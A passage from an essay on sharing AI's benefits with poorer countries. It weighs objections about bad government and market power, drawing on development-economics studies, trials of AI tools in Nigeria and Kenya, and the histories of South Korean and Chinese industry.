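The controls that make remote access safer also give the provider power over the user. A government that runs its hospitals and tax system on a foreign model would face serious disruption if the company or its home state suspended the service. Dennis and colleagues describe how a sharing scheme could begin generously and become coercive once the recipient depended on it. A powerful state could also restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in exchange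 for political support.

Conditions meant for safety can have a similar effect. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries gave up nuclear weapons while a few kept them, and this inequality has caused growing resentment. A country that accepted monitored chips might reasonably fear a similar, permanently lower status.

Geopolitics already partly determines which countries get access to AI. In January 2025 ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Belarus, China, Iran, Russia and Venezuela, all of which have since signed the WAICO treaty. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips on security grounds, but in 2024 it also pledged $100 million with partners for AI access and skills in developing countries. Leading states will probably become more reluctant to share AI as its value increases.

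In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue that benefit sharing is likely to reinforce the power of the United States and China. They see it as a form of soft power, like foreign aid, in which poorer countries must choose a supplier and with it an ally. They would look instead for countries with bargaining power. India, for example, was OpenAI's second-largest market, so it might demand both access to advanced systems and help to build its own. Similar leverage worked for Indonesia when it withheld virus samples. A small country with few paying customers has much less leverage, unless it negotiates as part of a group.

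A treaty could protect small countries more directly by limiting when a provider may cut them off. T7 recommends binding rights of access and clauses guaranteeing continuity of service. A government might, for instance, get six months' notice, a written reason and a hearing before a tribunal, and the provider could suspend access immediately only if somebody was misusing the model. Such a treaty would be closer to the WTO model than a patent licence is, because states would owe one another a specific duty and could bring a case over it. National security would be the hard part, because WTO agreements let members take measures they consider necessary for their essential security interests, and a state that wanted to withdraw an advanced model would almost certainly claim the same right.

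## The objection that poverty comes from bad government

Some critics think poor countries' real shortage is of teachers, nurses and honest officials. A treaty could guarantee Zambia access to an AI model, and a compulsory licence could make a drug cheaper in Brazil, but neither would supply them. The strong form of the critics' objection is that bad government causes poverty, and that any country with a decent government will acquire the technology it needs without an international institute. The weak form is that technology helps only where institutions let people use it. If the strong form is true, the GIJI is pointless, but if only the weak form is true, the GIJI could still help countries that have such institutions.

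### Rawls on political culture

The best-known philosophical version of the objection is in John Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* (1999), which discusses "burdened" societies that lack the means to fulfil their citizens' human rights. *Burdened societies* (2015), an entry in a reference work on Rawls, explains that he did not think their main burden was a lack of material goods. He thought every society, except perhaps in the Arctic, has enough resources to govern itself decently. He traced a people's wealth to its political culture, the religious, philosophical and moral traditions behind its institutions, and how industrious and cooperative its members are. In an earlier essay he wrote that the great evils in poorer societies were likely to be "oppressive government and corrupt elites".

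These are at least two different explanations. A political culture belongs to a whole people and changes slowly, whereas a corrupt elite may be a few hundred families whom everyone else wants gone. Korea's divergence is hard to explain by culture, because North and South shared a culture before the country was divided, and the South is now far richer. *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), by the economists Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, uses Korea and Germany as examples of how much institutions matter.

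The philosopher Ingram argues in *World Crisis and Underdevelopment* that the habits some experts blame for individuals' poverty are often rational short-term choices by people with few opportunities. Similarly, a country's apparent lack of industriousness may be a sensible response to a government that takes whatever people earn.

### Colonies where settlers died

It is hard to measure how much institutions matter because rich countries can afford better ones, so wealth and good courts would go together even if the courts did nothing for growth. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore looked for something that had shaped institutions long ago but could not affect incomes today in any other way. They chose the death rate among early Europeans in each colony.

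They argue that Europeans settled where they could expect to survive, and demanded the property rights and limits on government that they knew from home, as in Australia and Canada. Where settlers were likely to die, the colonial power tended to set up a state mainly to extract wealth, as Belgium did in the Congo. Both kinds of institutions outlived colonial rule. People at the time knew how deadly some places were. In one early settlement in Sierra Leone, 46% of the Europeans died within a year, and a British committee rejected an island in the Gambia River as too deadly even for convicts.

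The economists estimated settler death rates from records of deaths among soldiers, sailors and bishops. They measured present institutions with an index of how well a country protects investors against expropriation by the government. They used each country's settler death rate to predict its score on the index, then examined how income varied with the predicted score. Because today's wealth cannot change how many soldiers died two centuries ago, the method avoids mistaking an effect of wealth for a cause of it.

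In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, settler deaths explained more than a quarter of the variation in institutions. By the paper's estimate, raising Nigeria's institutions to Chile's level could eventually increase Nigerian incomes as much as sevenfold. Chile was more than eleven times as rich as Nigeria, so it would still have been at least one and a half times as rich. The working-paper version attributes about three quarters of the income differences among former colonies to institutions. African countries were no poorer than others with similar institutions.

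The method fails if the diseases that killed the settlers still keep countries poor. Malaria and yellow fever caused most of the settlers' deaths, and malaria is still common in much of Africa. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that local adults had considerable immunity. In Bengal and Madras, British troops died at a rate of 70 to 170 per thousand a year, compared with 11 to 13 for local troops. The results also held when the economists controlled for present-day malaria and life expectancy.

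The economist David Albouy challenged the death rates themselves, arguing that many came from neighbouring countries or mixed soldiers on campaign with soldiers in barracks. In their reply, *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011) agreed that a few extremely high rates might distort the results, but found that limiting the influence of these rates strengthened their main finding. This reasonably answers the concern about extreme values, but the other figures are still rough.

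Another criticism matters more for technology. Edward Glaeser and three other economists argued in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004) that settlers brought their education and skills with them as well as their laws. Researchers therefore can't easily use settler death rates to separate the effect of skills from the effect of laws. If skills caused much of the growth, poor countries may need schools at least as badly as they need secure property rights.

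Kvangraven, Kesar and Dutt (2024), in *The colonial origins of economics*, object to this whole account. Writing after Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson won the Nobel prize in economics, they argue that the prizewinners treat colonialism as a single shock in the past. In their view, some countries' good institutions depended on extraction from others, and settlers' secure property often began with the seizure of indigenous people's land. These arguments make it less plausible that rich countries achieved "good institutions" on their own, though they don't refute the statistical link between institutions and income.

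They also point out that European and American producers routinely violated one another's intellectual property well into the twentieth century. This helps the GIJI answer the worry that, if secure property makes countries rich, licensing a company's patent without its consent is the wrong policy. The countries that became rich did so with much weaker patent protection than TRIPS now requires, so a government can protect a farmer's land or a shopkeeper's savings without giving a drug company all the patent protection it wants.

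The evidence on institutions doesn't establish the strong form of the objection. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, countries with better institutions invest more in equipment and skills and use both more efficiently. Bad institutions may therefore keep a country poor partly by keeping technology out of use.

### Rulers who can sell and borrow

Thomas Pogge accepts that many poor countries have terrible governments, but he asks why these governments survive. In *“Assisting” the Global Poor* (2003), he argues against the Purely Domestic Poverty Thesis, the view that severe poverty has only domestic causes. Its defenders often point out that some former colonies have prospered while others haven't. Pogge compares this to the marks in one of his classes. Differences among the students may explain why some do better than others, but the whole class might have done better with a better teacher.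 Similarly, domestic differences may explain why one poor country outperforms another, while global rules hold all of them back.

He concentrates on two of these rules. Other states recognise whoever controls a country by force as its government, and this gives the ruler a "resource privilege", the power to sell the country's natural resources. If a general seizes a country and sells its oil, courts all over the world will protect the buyer's title, whereas someone who buys goods from thieves who seized a warehouse doesn't become their legal owner.

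The "borrowing privilege" lets the same general take out loans that the whole country must repay. He can use the money to stay in power. If a democratic government later replaces him, it inherits the debt. The prospect of borrowing also gives the next general another reason to attempt a coup.

Nigeria is Pogge's main example. When he wrote, it produced about 2 million barrels of oil a day, worth $10 billion to $20 billion a year, or between a quarter and a half of the economy. Whoever controlled this revenue could buy enough soldiers and weapons to hold power against the wishes of nearly everyone else. Military rulers had governed the country for 28 of the previous 32 years. Pogge also cites a study in which a one percentage point increase in the size of a country's resource sector reduced a democracy's chance of survival by half a percentage point.

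Rich countries also made corruption worse more directly. Until a convention against bribery took effect in 1999, most of them let their companies bribe foreign officials and deduct the bribes from their taxes.

Pogge's explanation works well for Nigeria but less well for a badly governed country with little to sell and few willing lenders. By his own figures, Indonesia's income per person grew by 4.3% a year from 1975 to 2001, despite its natural wealth and decades of authoritarian rule, while Nigeria's shrank by 0.7% a year. Domestic choices evidently matter a great deal. Changing the two privileges also wouldn't remove local customs that keep people poor, such as rules that stop women from owning land.

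More importantly for the GIJI, Pogge's reply is mainly about responsibility. It gives rich countries a stronger reason to act, but a patient whose clinic has no nurse goes without care whether a local minister or a foreign oil company is at fault. His reply might even imply that rich states should stop buying oil from dictators before they address patents.

Pogge's argument also suggests that some ways of sharing technology are safer than others under a bad ruler. The GIJI would let whoever governs a country decide whether to use a licence, so it would accept the kind of recognition he criticises. But a licence gives people little reason to stage a coup, because it can make an injection cheaper without giving the ruler money to buy weapons.

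Cash is riskier. If the yearly $488 billion from the Windfall Clause example were divided by population, Nigeria's share would be roughly $14 billion, about as much as the oil revenue that Pogge thinks invites coups. Paying this money to the treasury might give people more reason to seize the presidency, but sending it straight to people's phones or bank accounts would avoid much of this danger.

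### Technologies that arrive early and spread thinly

The strong form of the objection implies that technology explains little of the gap between rich and poor countries, but *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) finds that it explains much of the gap. The paper covers 25 major technologies, from spinning machines to the internet, in 139 countries over two centuries. It measures how many years each technology took to reach a country after its invention, called the adoption lag, and how intensively the country then used it. For instance, two countries may both have had telephones since 1900, while one has ten times as many lines for the size of its economy.

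Poor countries now get new technologies much sooner than they used to. The average adoption lag was 130 years for spinning machines, 49 for telephones, 14 for mobile phones and 6 for the internet. Lags have fallen everywhere, but faster outside the West (defined here as 17 rich countries, including Japan). But countries outside the West use a technology, on average, 47% as intensively as Western countries do, and this gap is wider for recent inventions than for old ones.

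The regressions in the paper make it possible to work out the typical figures for an invention at each end of the period:

| Year of invention | Lag in the West | Lag elsewhere | Use elsewhere, compared with the West |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

The difference in arrival times shrank from about 42 years to about three, while relative use fell by more than half.

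Comin and Mestieri then put these trends into a model of economic growth. The average Western income was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times the average elsewhere in 2000. In the model, the technology trends account for about 75% of this widening. Slow arrival of technology mattered most in the nineteenth century and low use in the twentieth.

These estimates come from a model and rest on assumptions about how technology raises output. The economists also discarded about a third of their estimates of adoption lags as implausible or imprecise. Poverty could partly explain low use, since poor people buy fewer cars. The economists allowed for this by assuming that demand for technology rises in proportion to income, and the pattern held when they relaxed that assumption.

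They don't try to explain why use diverged, but they mention possible causes, including missing roads, scarce credit, and interest groups that get politicians to restrict a technology. Some of these are failures of government, so the finding fits the weak form of the objection fairly well. It counts against the strong form, because technology does seem to account for a large part of the gap between rich and poor countries, though getting it into a country is no longer the main difficulty.

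The patent system can explain only a little of this gap. Nobody needs a patent licence to make a tractor of an old design, mix fertiliser or generate electricity, yet poor countries use all three much less than rich countries do. But patents may matter more now than they once did. A 20-year patent would usually have expired long before a technology that took 42 years arrived, but it may still be in force when a technology arrives after 14 years or less.

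### Laptops in Peru and footballs in Pakistan

To put a technology to use, a country needs skills, infrastructure, firms and public services, which economists call its absorptive capacity. A government can fail to provide these without being corrupt or oppressive. Papaioannou recounts how campaigners in the 1970s tried to get around the problem by designing simpler "appropriate technologies" for poor countries. Many of these used more capital and labour than their output was worth, and they were hard to spread beyond the places they were designed for.

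Peru's experience with laptops is an example of equipment arriving without the rest. Its government gave laptops to rural primary schools through One Laptop per Child, a programme to supply schoolchildren with cheap, sturdy computers. Julian Cristia and colleagues measured the results in a randomised trial of more than 300 schools, reported in *Technology and Child Development* (2017). After 15 months, participating schools had 1.18 computers per pupil, compared with 0.12 in the others. Pupils used the laptops at school and at home. They did no better in mathematics and language than pupils in the other schools, but made some gains on tests of general reasoning.

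The benefits might have taken longer to appear. Santiago Cueto and colleagues followed a larger group of 531 schools for about ten years in *Laptops in the Long Run*. They found no significant improvement in academic results, school completion or university enrolment. Pupils did become better at using computers. Their teachers received some training but made little use of the laptops in lessons.

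The Peruvian laptop programme failed because it lacked a good way to teach with the laptops, not because a patent holder withheld them or a dictator stole them. A GIJI licence for the laptop's design would have made the programme cheaper, but it would not have prevented the failure.

In Sialkot, a Pakistani city that makes footballs for export, the obstacle to adopting new technology was inside the factories. Workers cut pentagons out of sheets of artificial leather. David Atkin and colleagues designed a tool that fitted more pentagons onto each sheet, and gave it to 35 randomly chosen firms. The tool would have saved nearly all of them money, but after 15 months only a handful were using it (*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, 2017).

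The firms paid their cutters by the piece, and the new tool slowed the cutters down at first, so they would lose wages while the owner gained from the saved leather. Some workers therefore told the owner that the tool was no good. In some of the firms, the economists then offered one cutter and one printer about a month's pay if they could show the owner that they knew how to use it. Significantly more of those firms adopted the tool.

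The workers were behaving sensibly, although an observer who saw only the first 15 months might have blamed Pakistani culture or the Pakistani state. A small payment changed the workers' minds without any reform of government. Low absorptive capacity can therefore be much easier to fix than Rawls's emphasis on political culture suggests, provided somebody finds the obstacle. An international body in Geneva is unlikely to find one as local as how a workshop in Sialkot pays its cutters.

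### AI tools in Nigeria and Kenya

Trials of AI tools have had similarly mixed results. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), by Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank, describes a randomised trial in Benin City, Nigeria, in which secondary school students spent six weeks in after-school English sessions with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Their English improved by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move an average student up to about the 59th percentile. Students who attended more sessions gained more.

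This is a large gain for six weeks, especially compared with the results from Peru. But teachers supervised the sessions and guided the students' use of the chatbot, while the comparison group got no extra lessons. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the extra teaching time. The trial also can't show whether the gains will last.

In Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small business owners an AI adviser, also based on GPT-4, on WhatsApp. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports no average effect on the 640 owners' performance. But performance rose by about 15% among owners whose businesses were already doing well and fell by about 8% among those who had been struggling.

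Everybody with the adviser had the same access, so the difference must have come from the questions they asked, what they did with the answers, or the state of their businesses. An owner with some spare cash and a sense of which advice to ignore may profit from a suggestion that ruins a neighbour. If that pattern is common, free AI could widen inequality within a poor country even as it narrows the gap in access between countries. Both trials used a model that is now old. Better models should give fewer bad answers, but some shopkeepers would still lack the money to act on good ones.

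Health care provides a more encouraging case. Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Robert Korom and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 visits for *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, but the two groups' patients did not differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better. The clinics also had to coach staff to act on the warnings, because staff ignored many of them at first.

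OpenAI took part in this study and has an interest in the result, and a well-run private chain isn't typical of Kenyan health care. The study still suggests that a capable organisation can adopt a new technology successfully in a country where many public services are poor. The weak form of the objection should perhaps be about the school, clinic or firm that will use the technology as well as the national government.

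### What worked in Somalia

Some technologies have worked even where the state was weak or at war. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia in 1977, while the country was fighting Ethiopia. Vaccinators could succeed in such places because one dose gave long protection, the dried vaccine survived heat, and people could quickly learn to use the forked needle. An international campaign led by the WHO supplied much of the organisation that local health services lacked. *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* (2024), by Andrew Shattock and colleagues, estimates that vaccines have saved about 154 million lives since 1974.

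Polio has been harder to eradicate. Its vaccine requires several doses, and the disease has persisted in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where violence and distrust have kept vaccinators away from some children.

Mobile phones also spread in Somalia after its central government collapsed in 1991. Private companies built the networks, and customers paid in advance, so the companies didn't need courts to collect their bills. Elsewhere, mobile phones let people avoid state telephone monopolies that had kept them waiting years for a line. Comin and Mestieri's figures fit this account. Average use across their sample was about 34% of the Western level for landlines and 48% for mobile phones, although the gap is usually wider for more recent inventions.

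Phones have reduced poverty as well. M-Pesa, a Kenyan service introduced in 2007, lets people send money by text message. Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in *The Long-run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money* (2016) that it had lifted 194,000 households, about 2% of the country's total, out of extreme poverty. The state mattered, because Kenya needed a regulator willing to let a phone company handle people's money, but its main role was not to interfere.

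Technology can also improve government, as when people use their phones to organise politically or film the police. Governments can use the same phones to track their opponents, so technology could make government better or worse. But because it can change institutions, it is a mistake to treat them as fixed and then ask what technology they allow.

Lenacapavir lies somewhere between the smallpox vaccine and the laptops. Two injections a year are easier for a patient to keep up with than a daily pill, but someone has to test the patient for HIV first and give the next injection six months later.

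### How much a lower price can do

The GIJI's designers don't answer the bad-government objection directly. They would reply that the GIJI acts only where a licence would remove the obstacle. The IILJ text calls monopoly pricing "one important impediment to diffusion" and doesn't claim it is the only one. If a drug sits unused in a warehouse because there are no nurses to administer it, the GIJI should leave its patent alone.

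That answers the strong form of the objection well, and it would have kept the GIJI out of the Peruvian schools and the Sialkot workshops. But it is harder to apply when there are several obstacles at once, as there usually are. Suppose 1,000 people would benefit from a drug. Only 400 can reach a clinic that can provide it, and only a quarter of people, near a clinic or not, can afford the patent holder's price.

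| | High price | Low price under a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 400 people can reach a clinic | 100 treated | 400 treated |
| All 1,000 can reach a clinic | 250 treated | 1,000 treated |

A licence alone helps 300 more people, and new clinics alone help 150 more. Doing both helps 900 more, which is twice the sum of the separate gains. So the argument that a country should fix its government first is mistaken in this case, because better clinics achieve much less while the drug is expensive. But a licence alone still leaves 600 people untreated.

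The GIJI would have to decide whether 300 is enough. If its staff demanded evidence that a licence would solve the whole problem, they would abandon the worst-governed countries, where people probably need help most. If any improvement were enough, the GIJI might pay a great deal for licences that hardly anyone could use. In the earlier example, $20 million in compensation brought a product within reach of 8 million more people, at a cost of $2.50 each. If only one in ten of them could use it, the cost would rise to $25 per user, more than the product costs to make.

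One minor feature of the proposal could help with obstacles other than price. The GIJI would encourage what its designers call "diffusion entrepreneurship", in which charities and others find ways to spread useful inventions faster. It could, for example, reward a group that trained nurses to give lenacapavir, or one that worked out why a factory wasn't using a better tool. The designers give this feature no budget of its own, but the evidence on how poor countries use technology suggests it should be a much larger part of the plan.

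Many AI tools would have no price barrier for a licence to remove. The Kenyan business owners paid nothing for their adviser, and half of the problem was still what happened after they read its answers. Helping them would take credit, training or a better adviser. The GIJI's licensing power would remain useful for patented products that are expensive, easy to copy and simple to use, and whose buyers live within reach of a supplier. Lenacapavir in Brazil is close to the ideal case, because the country has manufacturers and a public health system with long experience of treating HIV. Few of the 25 technologies behind the income gap come close to meeting these conditions.

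## The objection that market position and control of technology decide who gains

A country with good schools and honest officials could adopt a technology nationwide and still see most of the gain go abroad. Critics who worry about this think Buchanan pays too little attention to power. Buchanan had asked readers to judge biomedical enhancement as part of the ethics of development. The philosopher Sagar Sanyal (2016) does so in *Biomedical Enhancement and Social Development* and concludes that Buchanan's plan for spreading enhancements is a politically conservative "techno-fix".

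Sanyal distinguishes conservatism in ethics from conservatism in politics. In debates about enhancement, an ethical conservative usually distrusts attempts to alter human nature, and Buchanan is plainly not one. But a person can welcome new technology and still want to leave ownership and power where they are. Sanyal compares the plan with neoliberal development policy, which lenders such as the IMF pressed on poor countries from the 1980s. That policy favoured low tariffs, privatisation, secure property rights and openness to foreign investors.

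The label fits the GIJI fairly well. Companies would keep their patents in rich markets, and the same people would own the laboratories. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane chose this deliberately, because a more radical plan would lose the support of governments they need. A plan that leaves power where it is can still get people an injection. The GIJI's conservatism becomes a serious problem only if the gains go to those who already have power. That might happen because poor countries have little bargaining power in the markets where they sell, or because the owners of a technology keep control of it after others have come to rely on it.

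### A shirt factory that halves its costs

Suppose ten factories in a poor country sew shirts for one European retailer. Each shirt takes $2 of imported cloth and $4 of wages, and sells for $6.50. Then a free AI tool cuts the wages needed for a shirt to $1, so the cost of making it falls from $6 to $3.

The first factory to get the tool can undercut the others at $6.40 and make $3.40 on every shirt. Once all ten have it, though, one offers $5 to win a bigger order, another offers $4, and the price keeps falling until profits are back to about 50 cents a shirt.

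| Per shirt | Before | After all ten have the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Price the retailer pays | $6.50 | $3.50 |
| Imported cloth | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Wages | $4.00 | $1.00 |
| Factory's profit | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Income that stays in the country | $4.50 | $1.50 |

The retailer saves $3 a shirt. Its customers get the saving if it faces strong competition at home, and otherwise its shareholders do. Neither group lives in the country that adopted the tool. That country would have to sell three times as many shirts to earn what it earned before. It could still gain if its displaced workers found other jobs that paid as well.

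Having only one large buyer makes things worse for the factories, because even if all ten agreed not to undercut one another, the retailer could threaten to move its order to another country. The factories would keep more of the saving if nobody else had the tool, if many retailers were competing for their shirts, or if they owned a brand shoppers asked for by name. Giving the tool to everyone removes the first of these advantages. The GIJI would even choose its licensees so that competition brought the price down.

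For lenacapavir that is the right policy, because Brazilian patients would get the lower price. The objection about market position is therefore weak against licensing medicines, or anything else that people in the country use themselves, but much stronger against the hope that spreading productive technology will make poor exporters rich.

### How AI could lower the value of cheap labour

The economists Korinek and Stiglitz make a similar argument about whole countries in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021). Many poor countries export goods that take a lot of labour to make. If AI reduces the world's demand for labour, those exports will buy fewer imports, and these countries may become poorer even though the world has become richer.

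In their simplest model, world output is *Y* = *K*ᵅ*L*¹⁻ᵅ, where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and α is capital's share of income. A labour-saving invention raises α. Producers adopt it if there is enough capital for it to increase output, and labour then gets a smaller share of a larger total. For a small increase in α, labour's income falls if capital per unit of labour is below *e* to the power 1/(1 − α), which is about 5.3 when α is 0.4.

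The table works this out for 100 units of labour when α rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

| Capital per unit of labour | World output | Labour's income |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Rises from 155 to 173 | Falls from 93 to 87 |
| 8 | Rises from 230 to 283 | Rises from 138 to 141 |

With 3 units of capital per unit of labour, the world becomes about 12% richer, but labour's income falls by 7%. A country that had only its labour to sell would lose that 7% without doing anything differently. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of a country that exports textiles and imports its food, where such a loss could push unskilled workers below subsistence.

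These results apply to the short run. Over time, higher returns encourage people to accumulate more capital, which raises wages again, and in a model with only capital and labour, workers normally end up better off. This may not happen if land or natural resources are scarce, because their owners can take the gains instead. AI could also raise the demand for labour, for example by helping people with less training do skilled work. Korinek and Stiglitz say the uncertainty is vast. They think China's economy has changed enough for it to be among the winners.

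A government can tax the winners and compensate the losers when both live in its territory, but not when the winners live in California and the losers in Bangladesh. This is one reason supporters of benefit sharing want an international body.

Under Korinek and Stiglitz's argument, workers in poor countries could lose their jobs even if nobody automates those jobs. A machinist in Dhaka could lose hers because a robot in Ohio can now sew the shirt more cheaply. *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality* (Roy, 2026) reports a World Bank finding from August 2026 that generative AI exposes jobs to automation over three times as often in rich countries as in poorer ones. This counts against the simplest version of the fear, that AI will automate jobs within poor countries, but not against Korinek and Stiglitz's argument. Generative AI also mostly produces text, images and code, so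 exposure to it is weak evidence about sewing jobs.

Recent trade figures fit the pessimistic view but don't prove it. Down To Earth's *AI boom masks deepening cracks in global economy, developing nations most exposed* reports that UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, found a narrow boom in products such as semiconductors and servers was sustaining world trade in 2026. The boom was concentrated in the United States and China, while traditional industries stagnated. Weak demand alone, without automation, could explain that stagnation.

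### What the forecasts leave out

In most forecasts, poor countries gain from AI, but less than rich ones. *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), estimates each region's productivity gain based on how many of its jobs AI could affect, how well prepared the region is and how much access it has to the technology. The paper then uses these estimates in a model of the world economy.

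| Region | Extra GDP after ten years, low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies outside Europe | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Emerging economies in Asia and elsewhere | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% |

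These figures assume that every region has unrestricted access. In another scenario, export restrictions and chip shortages halve the productivity gains of low-income countries and of emerging economies other than China. Their extra GDP then falls by about one percentage point on average. Raising their preparedness to the level of the best-prepared country in their group narrows the gap with rich countries but doesn't close it.

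The critics could fairly reply that the model leaves out most of what worries them. In the model, every region starts with a productivity gain, no profits go to foreign owners, and machines don't replace workers. The shirt factories would appear mainly as a success because they produce more per hour. The real gap between rich and poor countries may therefore be wider than the one in the table.

The total could also be much larger. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) includes a scenario in which world productivity grows about 2.7% a year, compared with 0.8% without AI. The scenario assumes the same boost for rich and poor countries, which the Bank calls especially optimistic for the poor ones.

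Data on AI use suggest that the gains are narrow so far. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) estimates the labour costs that AI saves, using records published by the AI company Anthropic. In developing economies, a small group of professionals accounted for virtually all of the savings, whereas in rich countries the savings were spread over more occupations. The records come from one company, so they may miss people who use cheaper or free models.

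Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, would put less weight on both access and bargaining power, because they think catching up depends mainly on a country's capacity to use new knowledge. They estimate that countries below a certain level of skills and education take about 65 years on average to leave the lowest-productivity group, compared with about 25 years for countries above it. This supports the objection about domestic institutions more than the one about market position. But even if a country left that group in 25 years, foreign buyers might take much of the gain.

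### When a local firm hires a foreign AI

A firm that sells only to local customers can also send income abroad. In *Burning the Bridge* (2026), the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati gives the example of an accounting firm that hands its routine work to a foreign AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. The firm's customers are still local, but part of what they pay now goes to a supplier overseas.

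In Levy Yeyati's model, the price depends on how the firm and the supplier split the saving. Leaving taxes aside,

price = *s* × cost of local workers + (1 − *s*) × supplier's own cost

where *s* is the supplier's bargaining share, between 0 and 1. Suppose a job costs $100 with local bookkeepers and the supplier can run an agent for $10. If *s* is 0.15, the firm pays $23.50. If *s* is 0.66, it pays $69.40. The firm saves money either way, so it switches. The country loses the bookkeepers' $100 of income unless they find other work, and it has to pay the supplier out of its export earnings.

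In the model with Brazil's accounts for 2014, greater use of agents in local services lowers the country's output, net of what it pays for them, if suppliers' share is above about 0.15. This holds however cheap the agents are to run. The threshold is higher for exporters, at about 0.66, because lower costs let them sell more abroad and earn the money to pay the supplier. For Mexico, the same formula gives thresholds of roughly 0.17 for local services and 0.45 for exporters.

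These thresholds apply only when wages have already fallen so low that people would stop working rather than accept less. With full employment, the cost saving raises output. In the model, people can also consume more while their country earns less, because accounting and other services become cheaper. Nobody has measured suppliers' bargaining share, so the thresholds don't show that Brazil is losing. But they do suggest that governments should care more about the terms on which local services buy AI than about how quickly they adopt it.

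### Who owns the computers and sets the terms

The share of the gains a supplier can bargain for depends partly on how many rivals it has, and leading AI developers are concentrated in the United States and China. AI costs a great deal to develop and very little to copy, and a company with many users gathers data that can improve its product. Korinek and Stiglitz think this favours a few "superstar" firms, and that the United States and China could become superstar countries. According to UN Geneva's *AI's $4.8 trillion future* (2025), 100 companies, mostly in those two countries, account for 40% of the world's private spending on research and development.

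Computing capacity is concentrated too. The World Bank reports that in mid-2025 emerging and developing economies had less than a quarter of the world's data-centre capacity, and low-income countries had less than 0.1%. The Bank counts China as an emerging economy, so the rest have much less than a quarter. Yet middle-income countries account for 40% of ChatGPT use. Many of their people and businesses already rely on computers in other countries.

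Governments can restrict the supply of chips. Since October 2022 the United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China, and its rules can cover chips made elsewhere with American technology. In January 2025 it announced a broader system that would have capped sales to most of the world, including Brazil, India and Zambia, but exempted about eighteen allies. A new administration withdrew the plan in May, before companies had to comply. The episode supports the critics because one government could draw up the caps, and drop them, without the consent of the countries affected.

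Companies add conditions of their own. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by a Russian company, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner, although India had not joined those sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Under OpenAI's terms of service, a local firm may build a business on the company's models but may not use their output to develop competing models.

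Dependence can also raise the price. In the bookkeeping example, suppose *s* is 0.5, so the firm pays $55. After some years, the experienced bookkeepers have retired and nobody has trained new ones, so returning to local work would cost $150. When the contract is renewed, the supplier can charge $80, although its own costs haven't changed. No single firm can prevent this by keeping its own bookkeepers, because one firm hardly affects the number of trained people in the country.

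Competition between suppliers would prevent it. If a rival offered the same work for $40, including the cost of switching, the first supplier couldn't charge $80, no matter how few bookkeepers were left. So access deepens dependence mainly where customers can't move their data and software to another provider.

### How South Korea and China learned from foreign companies

South Korea in the 1960s had many of the disadvantages the critics describe. It was poor, exported cheap goods such as clothing and wigs, and relied on foreign technology. After a coup in 1961, the new government took control of the banks and directed cheap loans to companies that met export targets. It protected the home market and generally preferred licensing foreign technology to allowing foreign ownership.

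Hyundai started by assembling cars for Ford in 1968. It then bought engine technology from Mitsubishi, hired British engineers and began producing its own model in 1975. It did not make an engine of its own design until 1991. In 1983 Samsung produced memory chips from a design it had licensed from Micron, then a small American company, after larger chipmakers had turned Samsung down. Samsung and another Korean company, SK Hynix, now make most of the fast memory that AI chips need.

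China could bargain with the size of its market. When its railway ministry bought high-speed trains in 2004, it required foreign manufacturers to transfer technology to Chinese partners. Like the retailer in the shirt example, the ministry was a single large buyer facing several sellers, but this time the buyer was in the poorer country. Siemens asked for too much in the first round and won nothing, then came back the next year with a lower price. Chinese companies now design and export their own high-speed trains.

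The same approach worked less well for cars. For decades, China required most foreign carmakers to build cars there through joint ventures with local companies, many of which were content to keep selling foreign models. BYD, now one of the world's largest makers of electric cars, grew out of a battery business rather than a joint venture.

These histories are evidence that market position can change. They also partly support the critics, because neither country moved up by getting access to technology and leaving the rest to the market. But many other governments protected their industries in the same decades and got expensive, unreliable products. South Korea could withdraw credit from companies that failed to export, and it had a well-educated workforce, American aid and an open American market. A government that copied South Korea's tariffs without holding companies to similar export requirements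 would probably get disappointing results.

### Whether today's rules allow the same path

Several WTO agreements now restrict policies that South Korea used. They prohibit all but the poorest members from subsidizing exports, and they prohibit governments from requiring foreign factories to buy local parts. South Korea didn't grant patents on medicines themselves until 1987, so its companies could legally copy foreign drugs by using a different production process. TRIPS now requires most countries to grant such patents. When China joined the WTO in 2001, it had to promise not to make technology transfer a condition for approving foreign investment.

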